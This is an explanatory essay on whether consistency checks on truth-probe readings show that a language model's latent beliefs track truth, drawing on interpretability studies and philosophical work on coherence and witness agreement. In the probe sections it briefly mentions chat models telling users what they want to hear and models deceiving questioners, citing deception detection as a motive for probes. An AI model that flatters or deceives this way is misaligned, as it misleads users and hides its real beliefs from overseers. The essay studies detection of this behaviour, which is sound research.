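# Cross-domain consistency as evidence that a language model's internal beliefs track truth

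## Probes, latent beliefs and consistency checks

A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and researchers have tried to read off from them whether the model represents a given statement as true. This internal representation is called the model's latent belief, and it may differ from the model's output. For many of the statements people most want to check, nobody knows the right answer, so researchers often test whether the readings are consistent with each other instead. A cross-domain check does this with statements from different subjects. For example, if the model represents a statement about physics as true, it should also represent as true a statement about cooking that follows from it.

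The value of such agreement depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the instrument measures the model's beliefs or some other property of the text, whether those beliefs are consistent with each other, and whether they are true. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. An accurate instrument will show inconsistent beliefs if the model has them, and a model whose beliefs are fully consistent may still be wrong about nearly everything.

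### Activations and probes

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the lists through a series of computations called layers, where each token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. The list at a given layer is called an activation. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, researchers studying how a model handles "The earth is round" usually take the activation at the end of the sentence.

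A probe is a separate and much smaller program that receives the activation and never the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. To train the probe, researchers collect statements they can confidently label true or false, run them through the model, and adjust the weights until p is near 1 for the true ones and near 0 for the false ones. If that works, the weights define a truth direction, a line through the space of possible activations along which true and false statements separate. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares the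 procedure to working out whether someone believes a claim using only a scan of their brain taken while they consider it.

A p of 0.88 is the probe's guess at the label, and it need not equal the model's credence, its degree of belief between 0 and 1, because training penalises the probe for its errors and leaves the model unchanged. The probe could also succeed in training by detecting any other property that happens to correlate with the labels. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applied truth probes to models playing a role, concedes that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

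### Why look inside

Asking a model what it believes is easier than probing it, but chat models are trained to give answers that people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that this makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Economists can pay people to report their beliefs sincerely. If a forecaster announces a credence x in an event and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not, she expects to earn the most by announcing her real credence. A model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. However, researchers can read and change every activation in a model and rerun it from the same state each time, which no psychologist can do with a person.

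Some evidence suggests that a model's activations contain information its answers don't reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models of seven to nine billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. A linear probe outperformed every score they built from the models' output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for the Gemma model. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. Because they trained the probe on labelled answers, the result shows that the information can be extracted, but not whether the model relies on it.

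The case for probes has weakened for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models for 16 different judgments and decisions on each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single degree of belief per case from the responses. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other responses, though it had much less in weak models. So asking a capable model for its view is often good enough. But none of these settings gave the models much reason to misreport their beliefs to the questioner, and detecting deception is one of the main reasons for building probes.

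### Checking without an answer key

Training a probe requires statements labeled true or false, but these labels are unavailable where the probe's readings would be most useful. For example, no one can label "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" without controversy. Consistency can be checked without labels. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. No one knows whether it is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a model's credences in the two should add up to 1.

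Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method for testing models whose answers people cannot grade. For example, a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They also tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, so a beginner can recognise a mistake when the engine evaluates equivalent boards differently, even without knowing the correct evaluation. In 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, the engine's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5.

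When a model fails a consistency check, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check cannot show which. Passing the check does not guarantee that the answers are right.

### La Paz, Lima and a pot of pasta

Take three statements from three subjects.

- Geography: La Paz is higher than Lima.
- Physics: water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitude.
- Cooking: pasta takes longer to boil in La Paz than in Lima.

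All three statements are true. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), water boils at 212 °F at sea level, and the boiling point drops by just under 1 °F for every 500 feet of elevation. Water therefore boils at roughly 190 °F in La Paz, which is at about 12,000 feet, while Lima is close to sea level. University of Arizona Cooperative Extension (2021) lists pasta among the foods that need more boiling time at elevation. Given that cooler water cooks food more slowly, the cooking statement follows from the other two. If a model either accepts or rejects each statement, there are eight possible combinations of answers.

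| La Paz is higher | Water boils cooler higher up | Pasta takes longer in La Paz | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts | accepts | consistent, all correct |
| accepts | accepts | rejects | **inconsistent**, one error |
| accepts | rejects | accepts | consistent, one error |
| accepts | rejects | rejects | consistent, two errors |
| rejects | accepts | accepts | consistent, one error |
| rejects | accepts | rejects | consistent, two errors |
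| rejects | rejects | accepts | consistent, two errors |
| rejects | rejects | rejects | consistent, all wrong |

The check excludes one pattern, in which two of the three beliefs are correct, but passes the pattern in which all three are wrong. Errors can even cancel. A model that believes La Paz is lower than Lima and that water boils hotter at higher altitudes will validly reach the correct conclusion that pasta takes longer to cook in La Paz. A stricter check could add the premise that boiling temperature is the only relevant difference between the two cities. This would also exclude the two patterns in which the model rejects only the geography or only the physics, but the all-wrong pattern would still pass.

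*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures how demanding a rule is by taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of patterns the rule allows. A rule of the form "A and B, so C" allows seven of eight patterns, or 0.193 bits. The rule that a model should accept exactly one of a statement and its negation allows two of four, or 1 bit. A model that answered by coin flip would therefore pass the La Paz check seven times in eight. It would pass twenty unrelated checks of that kind about 7% of the time, which is roughly its chance of passing four negation checks. Coin-flipping is also easier to rule out than a model that has learned a systematic falsehood or a probe that tracks what most people believe, because their failures would not be random.

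When beliefs are probabilities rather than yes or no, the rule becomes P(cooking) ≥ P(geography) + P(physics) − 1. A model that is 90% sure of each premise has to be at least 80% sure of the cooking claim. A model that is 60% sure of each only has to be 20% sure, so the check is much weaker for claims the model is uncertain about, which are often the ones people want to check.

### Four things called consistency, and transfer

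*Negation consistency* concerns a statement and its denial. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a Llama 2 model that answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Such failures are common in small open models. Richardson and colleagues tested twelve, with up to 14 billion parameters, and none satisfied the negation rule better than the coin-flip baseline on more than about 23% of examples. They used next-word probabilities from models without chat training, so the figure doesn't directly measure the consistency of probe readings.

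*Paraphrase consistency* requires the same reading for different wordings of the same fact, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measured how much models' answers changed under rewording and how far their answers to complementary questions were from adding up to one. The mismatch between complements was larger for every model tested, so paraphrase consistency is weak evidence that a model is also consistent between opposites.

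*Logical combination* covers sentences built from other sentences. A method that reads a model's belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and", and the joint claim should never get a higher credence than either part. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested conditionals. Its probes sorted statements in 12 models into believed, disbelieved and neither, and also read sentences of the form "Given x, P". The readings for x, for P and for the conditional seldom obeyed the laws of probability exactly, but they usually needed only a small correction, with a median between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. The paper paired city locations with city locations and medicines with medicines, so it shows near-coherence only within subjects.

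The La Paz check tests links between subjects. In an example from the survey by Cheng and colleagues, a model answers "yes" when asked whether a magpie is a bird and whether birds have wings, but "no" when asked whether a magpie has wings. This is the same kind of failure within a single subject, zoology. In the cross-domain version, the premises come from different bodies of knowledge, in which a model might plausibly go wrong for different reasons. The survey also lists "factuality consistency", meaning agreement with real-world knowledge, which is the same thing as accuracy.

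Transfer is different from consistency. A probe trained on statements about cities transfers if it also separates true from false statements about plants, whether or not the two sets of statements are logically related. Two separate probes, one for geography and one for cooking, could give readings that satisfy the La Paz rule even if neither probe transfers. Conversely, a probe that transferred perfectly would give inconsistent readings for a model with inconsistent beliefs. Inconsistent readings alone therefore do not show whether the problem is in the model's beliefs or in the probe.

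### Four standards for a belief-like representation

A probe may find a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for treating such a representation as belief-like. They hold that a representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the readings should be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. They include this standard because we attribute beliefs to a model to explain why it succeeds, and true beliefs explain success where merely reasonable ones may not. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that she is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder subjects, such as monetary policy, for later. The standard is specific to belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026)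 applied all four standards to supposed emotion representations in models and found no analogue of accuracy, because there is no fact for an emotion representation to be correct about.

*Coherence* covers negation, paraphrase and logical combination, as well as the La Paz check. Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for it. First, theories of rational belief require degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms. Second, a measuring technique should return the same value when it measures the same thing twice. Third, if the readings for "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than or equal to seven" differed widely, no one could say what the model's view was.

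*Uniformity* requires that one decoding method work across subjects, or in other words, that it transfer. Its proponents admit that this standard is pragmatic and that many accounts of belief do not include it. The standard is useful because a uniform representation would let researchers read a model's beliefs in areas where they have no labels. However, the proponents' evidence in 2024 was weakly against uniformity.

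*Use* requires the model to act on the representation. Researchers can test for this by pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward the false end of the truth direction and checking whether the model stops recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Testing for use is harder in general, because a model trying to deceive would also do better with true beliefs, and nobody can fully explain how a model gets from its representations to its output.

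None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards is enough alone. An accuracy test requires settled claims, and among those the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that scientists accept, so a probe for either property would score well. Coherence alone is weaker still, because a probe for "most Westerners believe this" can pass many of the same coherence tests as a probe for truth. Contrast-consistent search, which trains probes on consistency without labels, is open to this objection. Herrmann and Levinstein intend the standards to be used together to identify beliefs. Even a representation that did well on all four could be wrong about claims that nobody can check, because the accuracy test covers only settled claims.

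## When agreement between reports is evidence of truth

Philosophers have long debated whether agreement is a sign of truth, and their standard example is a group of witnesses who tell the same story. In this debate, a set of claims is usually called "coherent" only if the claims support each other as well as obeying the rules of logic and probability. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, borrow an example from the epistemologist Laurence BonJour. One set consists of "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black". Another consists of "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday". Both sets are consistent, but only the claims about ravens cohere. The La Paz claims cohere in the same way, since two of them together imply the third.

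### Lewis and BonJour

In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis described several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, and the story may have been improbable to begin with. But a false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if several told the same one. Lewis compared this to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a large heap. He concluded that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*).

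Lewis wanted to use this reasoning to defend memory. Any one memory may be wrong, but memories that fit together could earn a high degree of trust. He required the reports to be independent and each to have some credibility of its own, however slight. Without independence, he argued, unreliable reporters could make their stories count as evidence of truth by agreeing on them beforehand (quoted in Olsson, 2002, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*).

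BonJour dropped the second condition in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He wanted to explain how beliefs can be justified if every belief needs a reason and every reason needs another. Foundationalists end this chain with basic beliefs that are credible without further support. BonJour denied that there are any, and held that coherence justifies whole systems of beliefs at once. Since a novel can be coherent without being true, he also required that the system keep absorbing beliefs that arise without inference, as when someone looks up and finds herself believing that it is raining. If a system takes in such beliefs for years and remains coherent, its coherence needs an explanation. BonJour argued that with enough agreement between independent reports, truth becomes "the only available explanation", even if the witnesses are habitual liars.

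### The arithmetic of agreement

Probability theory can settle part of this dispute. Suppose that there are ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty, as in an example from Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*. Two witnesses each name the culprit with probability r, and when they are wrong they are equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects. The chance that both name the culprit is r². The chance that both name the same innocent suspect is ((1 − r)/9)² for each of the nine, or (1 − r)²/9 in total. With n possible answers instead of ten, this gives:

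P(true given agreement) = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/(n − 1))

In *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, Van Cleve credits a formula of this kind to the philosopher Michael Huemer, who published it in 1997. The formula gives the following probabilities that two agreeing witnesses are right.

| Chance that each witness is right (r) | 2 possible answers | 10 possible answers | 100 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
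| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.95 | more than 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | more than 0.99 | more than 0.99 |

With ten suspects and r = 0.5, the first witness raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 10% to 50%, and a second witness who names the same suspect raises it to 90%. With r = 0.1, the witnesses do no better than guessing, and their agreement leaves the probability at 10%.

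The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a report if it is true divided by its probability if it is false. Here the ratio is r(n − 1)/(1 − r), and each independent report multiplies the odds by it. At r = 0.5 and n = 10 the ratio is 9, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1 after one report and to 9:1 after two. At r = 0.1 the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1:9 however many witnesses agree. If witnesses have no individual credibility, then, their agreement is not evidence that the report is true. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who report different claims that support each other, such as "Robert has a gun" and "Robert is a professional criminal". If neither report is evidence for its own claim, the two together don't change the probability that both claims are true.

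Lewis was right that each witness needs some credibility, but he seems to have required too much. Van Cleve reads him as requiring each report to be more likely true than false, and the table shows that this is unnecessary. With ten possible answers, two witnesses who are each wrong 70% of the time are right 62% of the time when they agree. BonJour was right that agreement can make a report credible even when each witness is usually wrong, but he was wrong about habitual liars. If each witness names the culprit only 5% of the time, less often than a guesser would, their agreement lowers the probability that the person they name is guilty from 10% to about 2%.

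Roche defends BonJour by proposing that a report "lacks credibility" when it leaves its claim with a probability of 0.5. On that definition, agreement between reports that lack credibility can be strong evidence. But the definition also covers a report that raises a suspect's probability of guilt from 10% to 50%, which is strong evidence by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the definition as non-standard.

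Agreement on yes-or-no questions is much weaker evidence, because two witnesses who are both wrong must give the same answer. If two independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time, an answer they agree on is 95% likely to be correct when they choose among ten suspects, but only 69% likely when they answer yes or no. Ten such witnesses would all have to give the same yes-or-no answer for it to be 98% likely to be correct. This matters for truth probes, which also sort statements into just two classes.

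Every cell in the table describes perfect agreement, yet the probabilities range from 1% to more than 99%. To work out how probable a coherent story is, we therefore need some idea of how reliable its sources are. Olsson used this point against Lewis, who thought that memory had a positive initial credibility that could not be measured and did not need to be. Olsson and Shogenji found in *Can we trust our memories?* that the strong link Lewis needed between coherence and probability depends on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities one cannot tell apart deserve equal probability.

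### What independence requires

Even when witnesses are independent, one witness's report can make a matching report from the other more likely. If each is right half the time and the first names Smith, the chance that the second will also name Smith rises from 10% to 28%, because Smith is now more likely to be guilty. The formula requires conditional independence, which means that, given who the culprit is, one witness's report doesn't change how likely the other is to name any particular suspect.

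If the second witness always copies the first, their agreement was certain in advance and adds nothing. If the second witness only might have copied, agreement is still evidence, but weaker. With ten suspects and witnesses who each name the culprit half the time (r = 0.5), agreement between independent witnesses makes it 90% likely that the person they name is guilty. A 10% chance that the second witness copied the first lowers that to 79%. A 50% chance lowers it to 59%, not far above the 50% that one witness provides.

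Reports can depend on each other without being copies. In a murder case that Bovens and Hartmann describe, one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but if all three sources saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest, the story rests on one observation and its coherence adds no evidence that it is true.

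Witnesses can also share an error without communicating. Suppose that everyone who misidentifies the culprit picks the same innocent lookalike. With r = 0.5, two witnesses are then as likely to agree on the lookalike as on the culprit, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one witness's report. *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science* (Hudson 2026) gives the example of a getaway car with a trick licence plate that displays false characters. Ten people with good eyesight read it from different angles and all report the same wrong number. Hudson concludes that convergence has no special power to establish truth. That conclusion is too strong, because the witnesses' errors are perfectly correlated given the car's real number, which violates the independence condition. But the example shows how hard independence is to verify, since the witnesses never spoke to each other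 and their agreement looks the same as it would if the plate were genuine.

### Does more coherence mean more probable truth?

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. In their example, a detective believes that a Mr Dunnit had a motive for murder and that credible witnesses saw him commit it, but also that another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. Then she learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. The twin explains the conflict, so her beliefs become more coherent. But she has added a claim that her earlier beliefs did not imply, and a longer list of claims is less likely to be all true than a shorter list it contains.

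The mathematics is correct, but it leaves out the detective's grounds for believing in the twin. The relevant probabilities are those that take her grounds into account. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson showed in 2002 that a larger and more coherent set can then be more probable than the smaller one. A simpler case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in place of Dunnit, shows this. Jane reports that a pet called Tweety is a bird, Carl that Tweety cannot fly, and Rick that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose that each report is five times as likely if true as if false, and that 1,000 pets divide as in the table below. The weight of each kind of pet is its number divided by five once for each report that would be false of it.

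| Kind of pet | Number | Weight after Jane and Carl | Weight after Rick as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Other flightless birds | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Birds that fly | 490 | 98 | 19.6 |
| Flightless pets other than birds | 490 | 98 | 19.6 |
| Bats | 10 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

Before any reports, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is 1%, and the chance that Tweety is a penguin is 0.8%. The second is lower because there is more to get wrong, which is Klein and Warfield's point. After Jane's and Carl's reports, the chance that both are right is about 5% (10 out of 206.4). After Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, the chance that all three are right is about 17% (8 out of about 47.7). Rick's report makes the whole story more probable, even though it adds a claim, because Tweety's being a penguin would explain how the other two reports could both be true.

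Greater coherence does not always make a set of reports more probable, even when everything else is equal. Bovens and Hartmann proved this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) and discuss the result further in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*. They assume that the reports are conditionally independent, that the sources are fallible but better than guessers, and that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not on who reports them. When comparing two sets, they hold fixed the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that every claim in the set is true.

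They prove this by finding two sets of three claims where the reliability of the sources determines which set is more probable after the reports. The table below gives an example with made-up numbers. Its last two columns give the probability that all three claims are true after three reports, first when each source is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and then when each source is only twice as likely.

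| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | After strong reports | After weak reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 92% | 31% |
| Set T | 10% | 20% | 0% | 70% | 83% | 35% |

With strong reports, S is more probable because it is wrong only if two sources have failed, while T may be wrong through a single failure. With weak reports, T is more probable because even three failures are fairly likely, so the ways T could be entirely false lower its probability less than the ways S could be mostly false lower that of S. Any measure of coherence therefore faces a counterexample, from weak reports if it ranks S above T, from strong reports if it ranks T above S, and from both if it ranks them equally. Bovens and Hartmann conclude that some pairs of sets have no coherence ranking, although others, including the ravens and the unrelated claims, can be ranked.

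Olsson reached a similar result in a different way in *Against Coherence* (2005). He considers two witnesses who make the same report and whose reliability is uncertain, so their agreement can change our estimate of it. He fixes the initial probability that they are reliable and varies the prior probability of the claim. He shows that, for any measure on which the coherence of such a pair of reports depends on the prior, we can choose the initial probability of reliability so that the more coherent pair is less likely to be true.

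### Replies to the proofs

Huemer argued against BonJour in a 1997 paper but later changed his mind about what such proofs establish. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he argues that coherentists can reject the proofs' assumptions, including conditional independence. He argues that they need only assume that, once the first witness has asserted a claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

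An extreme case shows how this could work. Suppose two witnesses give the same answer, "yes" or "no" at random, if Smith is guilty, and opposite answers if he is innocent. One witness's answer is no evidence by itself, but two yeses prove his guilt, and so do two noes. Huemer showed that this problem is general. If neither report is evidence for a claim alone but the two together are, then it is also evidence for the claim when both witnesses fail to assert it.

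He avoids this by redefining what it means for a witness to lack credibility. On the new definition, the claim's probability stays the same when one witness asserts it and the other does not. Agreement can still raise the probability. But the definition also gives Lewis most of what he wanted. After the first witness asserts the claim, the second may or may not agree. Agreement would raise the claim's probability above its original value, and a lack of agreement would leave it at that value, so the first report must already have raised it a little. The first witness therefore has some credibility in the ordinary sense.

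Huemer's objections to the impossibility results are stronger. The results assume that coherence depends only on content, but two witnesses who each assert a claim once support it more than one witness who asserts it twice, even though the content is the same. He also argues that a fair comparison must hold fixed the prior probability of each claim, not just the probability that all of them are true. This would rule out the comparison between S and T. If the claims within each set are equally likely, each claim has a prior probability of 40% in S and about 23% in T. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2006) also describes ways for coherentists to escape both results. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, holding more and more fixed risks making coherence a guide to truth by definition. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

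Another response is to accept the proofs and ask how often the exceptions arise. The philosopher Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures, more coherent sets are more probable in most cases. Coherence could therefore be a useful rule of thumb even though no measure of it is infallible. But like the proofs, this finding concerns sources that are independent and individually credible, so it doesn't support relying on coherence when either condition fails.

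### The accuracy argument

A different argument applies to coherence in the narrower sense of obeying the laws of probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved its central result, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce developed it into a defence of the claim that credences, or degrees of belief, should obey those laws. The argument starts by measuring how far credences are from the truth. Each true statement gets the value 1 and each false one gets 0. The measure is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the credences, so a lower total means more accurate credences.

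Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. Their squared-error penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate in both cases, with a penalty of 0.50, so anyone who cares about accuracy has a reason to move to them without learning anything about A.

The general proof is geometric. If we plot the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other, the truth lies at either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent credences form the line segment between them. Moving from any point off this segment to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both ends. If the two credences add up to 1 + e, this move subtracts e/2 from each and reduces the penalty by e²/2. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the reduction is the 0.02 found above. Coherent credences can't be improved this way, because moving closer to one end of the segment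 means moving away from the other.

The argument depends on the choice of penalty. If errors were not squared, 0.6 and 0.6 would tie with 0.5 and 0.5, at a total of 1 each. Defenders of the argument have a reason to prefer squaring. With unsquared errors, a person who thinks A is 60% likely minimises her expected penalty by reporting that she is certain of A, so the measure rewards overconfidence.

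The argument shows only that each incoherent set of credences has some coherent alternative that is more accurate. An incoherent set can still be more accurate than other coherent sets. Credences of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A are incoherent, but if A is true their penalty is 0.05, a tenth of the penalty for the coherent credences 0.5 and 0.5. The gain from becoming coherent can also be tiny compared with the penalty for being wrong. Credences of 1 in A and 0 in not-A are coherent, but if A is false their penalty is 2, the highest possible.

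## When varied evidence confirms more strongly

Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Philosophers of science generalize this idea as the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Scientists often act on it. When physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light in 2011, they said they looked forward to independent measurements. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) uses the case to show what independence means in practice. The ICARUS experiment used neutrinos from the same CERN beam but had its own detector, so a fault in OPERA's detector could not distort both results. Such a fault is now the official explanation of OPERA's measurement.

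The phrase "other things equal" needs a precise meaning. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compare the thesis to the claim that a varied set of investments earns more than an unvaried one. A fair test of that claim would not put highly rated investments in one set and poorly rated ones in the other. Similarly, their model gives the hypothesis the same prior probability whether the evidence is varied or not, and each report the same strength on its own. They then calculate how probable the hypothesis is in each case once every report has come back positive. Later models keep these rules.

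### The textbook proof

The philosophers John Earman, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach measured variety by how little one piece of evidence leads us to expect the next. Suppose that a hypothesis h entails two results, e1 and e2, so that both are certain if h is true. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(h | e1, e2) = P(h) / (P(e1) × P(e2 | e1))

The less expected the second result is after the first, the more it raises the probability of h. For example, suppose h has a prior probability of 20% and the first result has a probability of 40%. The first result then raises the probability of h to 50%. If the second test nearly repeats the first, and its result was 90% likely after the first, the probability of h rises only to 56%. If the second test is quite different, and its result was 60% likely after the first, the probability rises to 83%.

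The proof depends on the assumption that h entails the evidence, and few hypotheses do. A disease may not cause all its usual symptoms, and even when it does, a faulty test can miss them. Bovens and Hartmann dropped the assumption and found exceptions to the thesis.

### Sources that answer at random

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is reliable with probability ρ, and a reliable source is always right. An unreliable source is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability α whatever the truth is. Nobody knows in advance whether a source is reliable.

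In the simplest case, the reports are about the hypothesis itself. Let ρ = 0.2, α = 0.2 and the prior probability be 0.5. If the hypothesis is true, one source gives two positive reports either because it is reliable (0.2) or because it is unreliable and answers yes twice by chance (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032). If the hypothesis is false, only the second explanation is possible. Two separate sources each give a positive report with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 if the hypothesis is true and 0.16 if it is false.

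| | Two positive reports if true | Two positive reports if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, asked twice | 0.232 | 0.032 | 7.25 | 0.88 |
| Two independent sources | 0.130 | 0.026 | 5.06 | 0.84 |

Asking the same source again is better here because a repeated positive report raises trust in the source. An unreliable source, which answers at random and says yes only a fifth of the time, is unlikely to say yes twice in a row. The probability that the source is reliable is 38% after one positive report and 76% after two. If two sources each give one positive report, the probability that at least one is reliable is only 67%. A positive report from a reliable source makes the hypothesis certain, while reports from unreliable sources alone leave it at its prior of 50%. The probability of the hypothesis is therefore 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.5 =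 0.88 with one source and 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.84 with two, as shown in the table (calculated before rounding).

To find out when this happens in general, we can write the two likelihood ratios as follows.

One source: 1 + ρ / (α²(1 − ρ))

Two sources: (1 + ρ / (α(1 − ρ)))² = 1 + 2ρ / (α(1 − ρ)) + ρ² / (α²(1 − ρ)²)

Subtracting 1 from each and multiplying by α²(1 − ρ)²/ρ leaves 1 − ρ for the single source and 2α(1 − ρ) + ρ for the pair. The single source therefore wins when:

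α < (1 − 2ρ) / (2(1 − ρ))

At ρ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.375, so α = 0.2 is well inside the region where a single source confirms more strongly. The threshold reaches zero at ρ = 0.5, and from there on two sources always confirm more strongly, because repetition adds little when trust in a source is already high. If we give every combination of ρ and α equal weight, the single source confirms more strongly in about 15% of them.

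Bovens and Hartmann also used their model to argue against the textbook measure of variety. They kept ρ and α at 0.2 but had the instruments report on a consequence of the hypothesis, which holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if false. After one positive report, a second is 51% likely from the same instrument and 30% likely from a new one. By the textbook measure, the repeated reports are therefore less varied, yet they raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, compared with 0.77 for reports from two instruments.

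In this model, five positive reports in a row from the single source in the table would raise the probability of the hypothesis to 99.9%. Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, object that the model leaves out systematic bias, so such a series never starts to look too good to be true.

### Sources with a systematic bias

Claveau had made a similar objection in 2013. Suppose an economist wants to know whether long unemployment benefits cause high unemployment in France, and computes the correlation between the two across industrial countries. It may be misleading, perhaps because some third factor drives both. If she runs the same command on the same data again, she will get the same number. But in Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable procedure might give a different answer the second time, so a matching answer is evidence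 that the procedure works. OPERA's critics suspected a systematic error, so getting the same result again with the same equipment would have given them no reason to change their minds.

Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a source that is stuck on one answer. An unreliable source now either always gives a positive report, with probability α, or always gives a negative one. α is still the probability that an unreliable source gives a positive report, but the uncertainty is about which way the source is stuck, and asking again cannot resolve it. The model suits cases such as a researcher who reworks the data until they please a sponsor, or a drug trial in animals that differ from humans in a relevant way. It doesn't cover miscalibrated instruments, such as a clock known to run ten seconds slow, because their readings are biased but can be corrected.

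With this change, the thesis holds for the comparison between one source and two. A second report from the same source adds nothing, so the likelihood ratio stays where the first report left it:

L = (ρ + α(1 − ρ)) / (α(1 − ρ))

Two independent sources give L², which is larger than L because L is above 1 whenever a source has any chance of being reliable. With ρ and α both at 0.2, L is 2.25. One source then raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.69, however many times we ask it. Two sources raise it to 0.84, as they do in Bovens and Hartmann's model. The two models differ only in what they imply about repetition.

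### Varying the source and varying the consequence

Evidence can also vary in what it is about. Claveau and Grenier give the example of climate change in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. If climate change is proceeding faster than expected, unusually warm years are more likely in many regions, though not certain in any one of them. Researchers can therefore add variety by using a second team, a second region, or both. Claveau and Grenier call an unusually warm year in a given region a testable consequence, meaning a claim that is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

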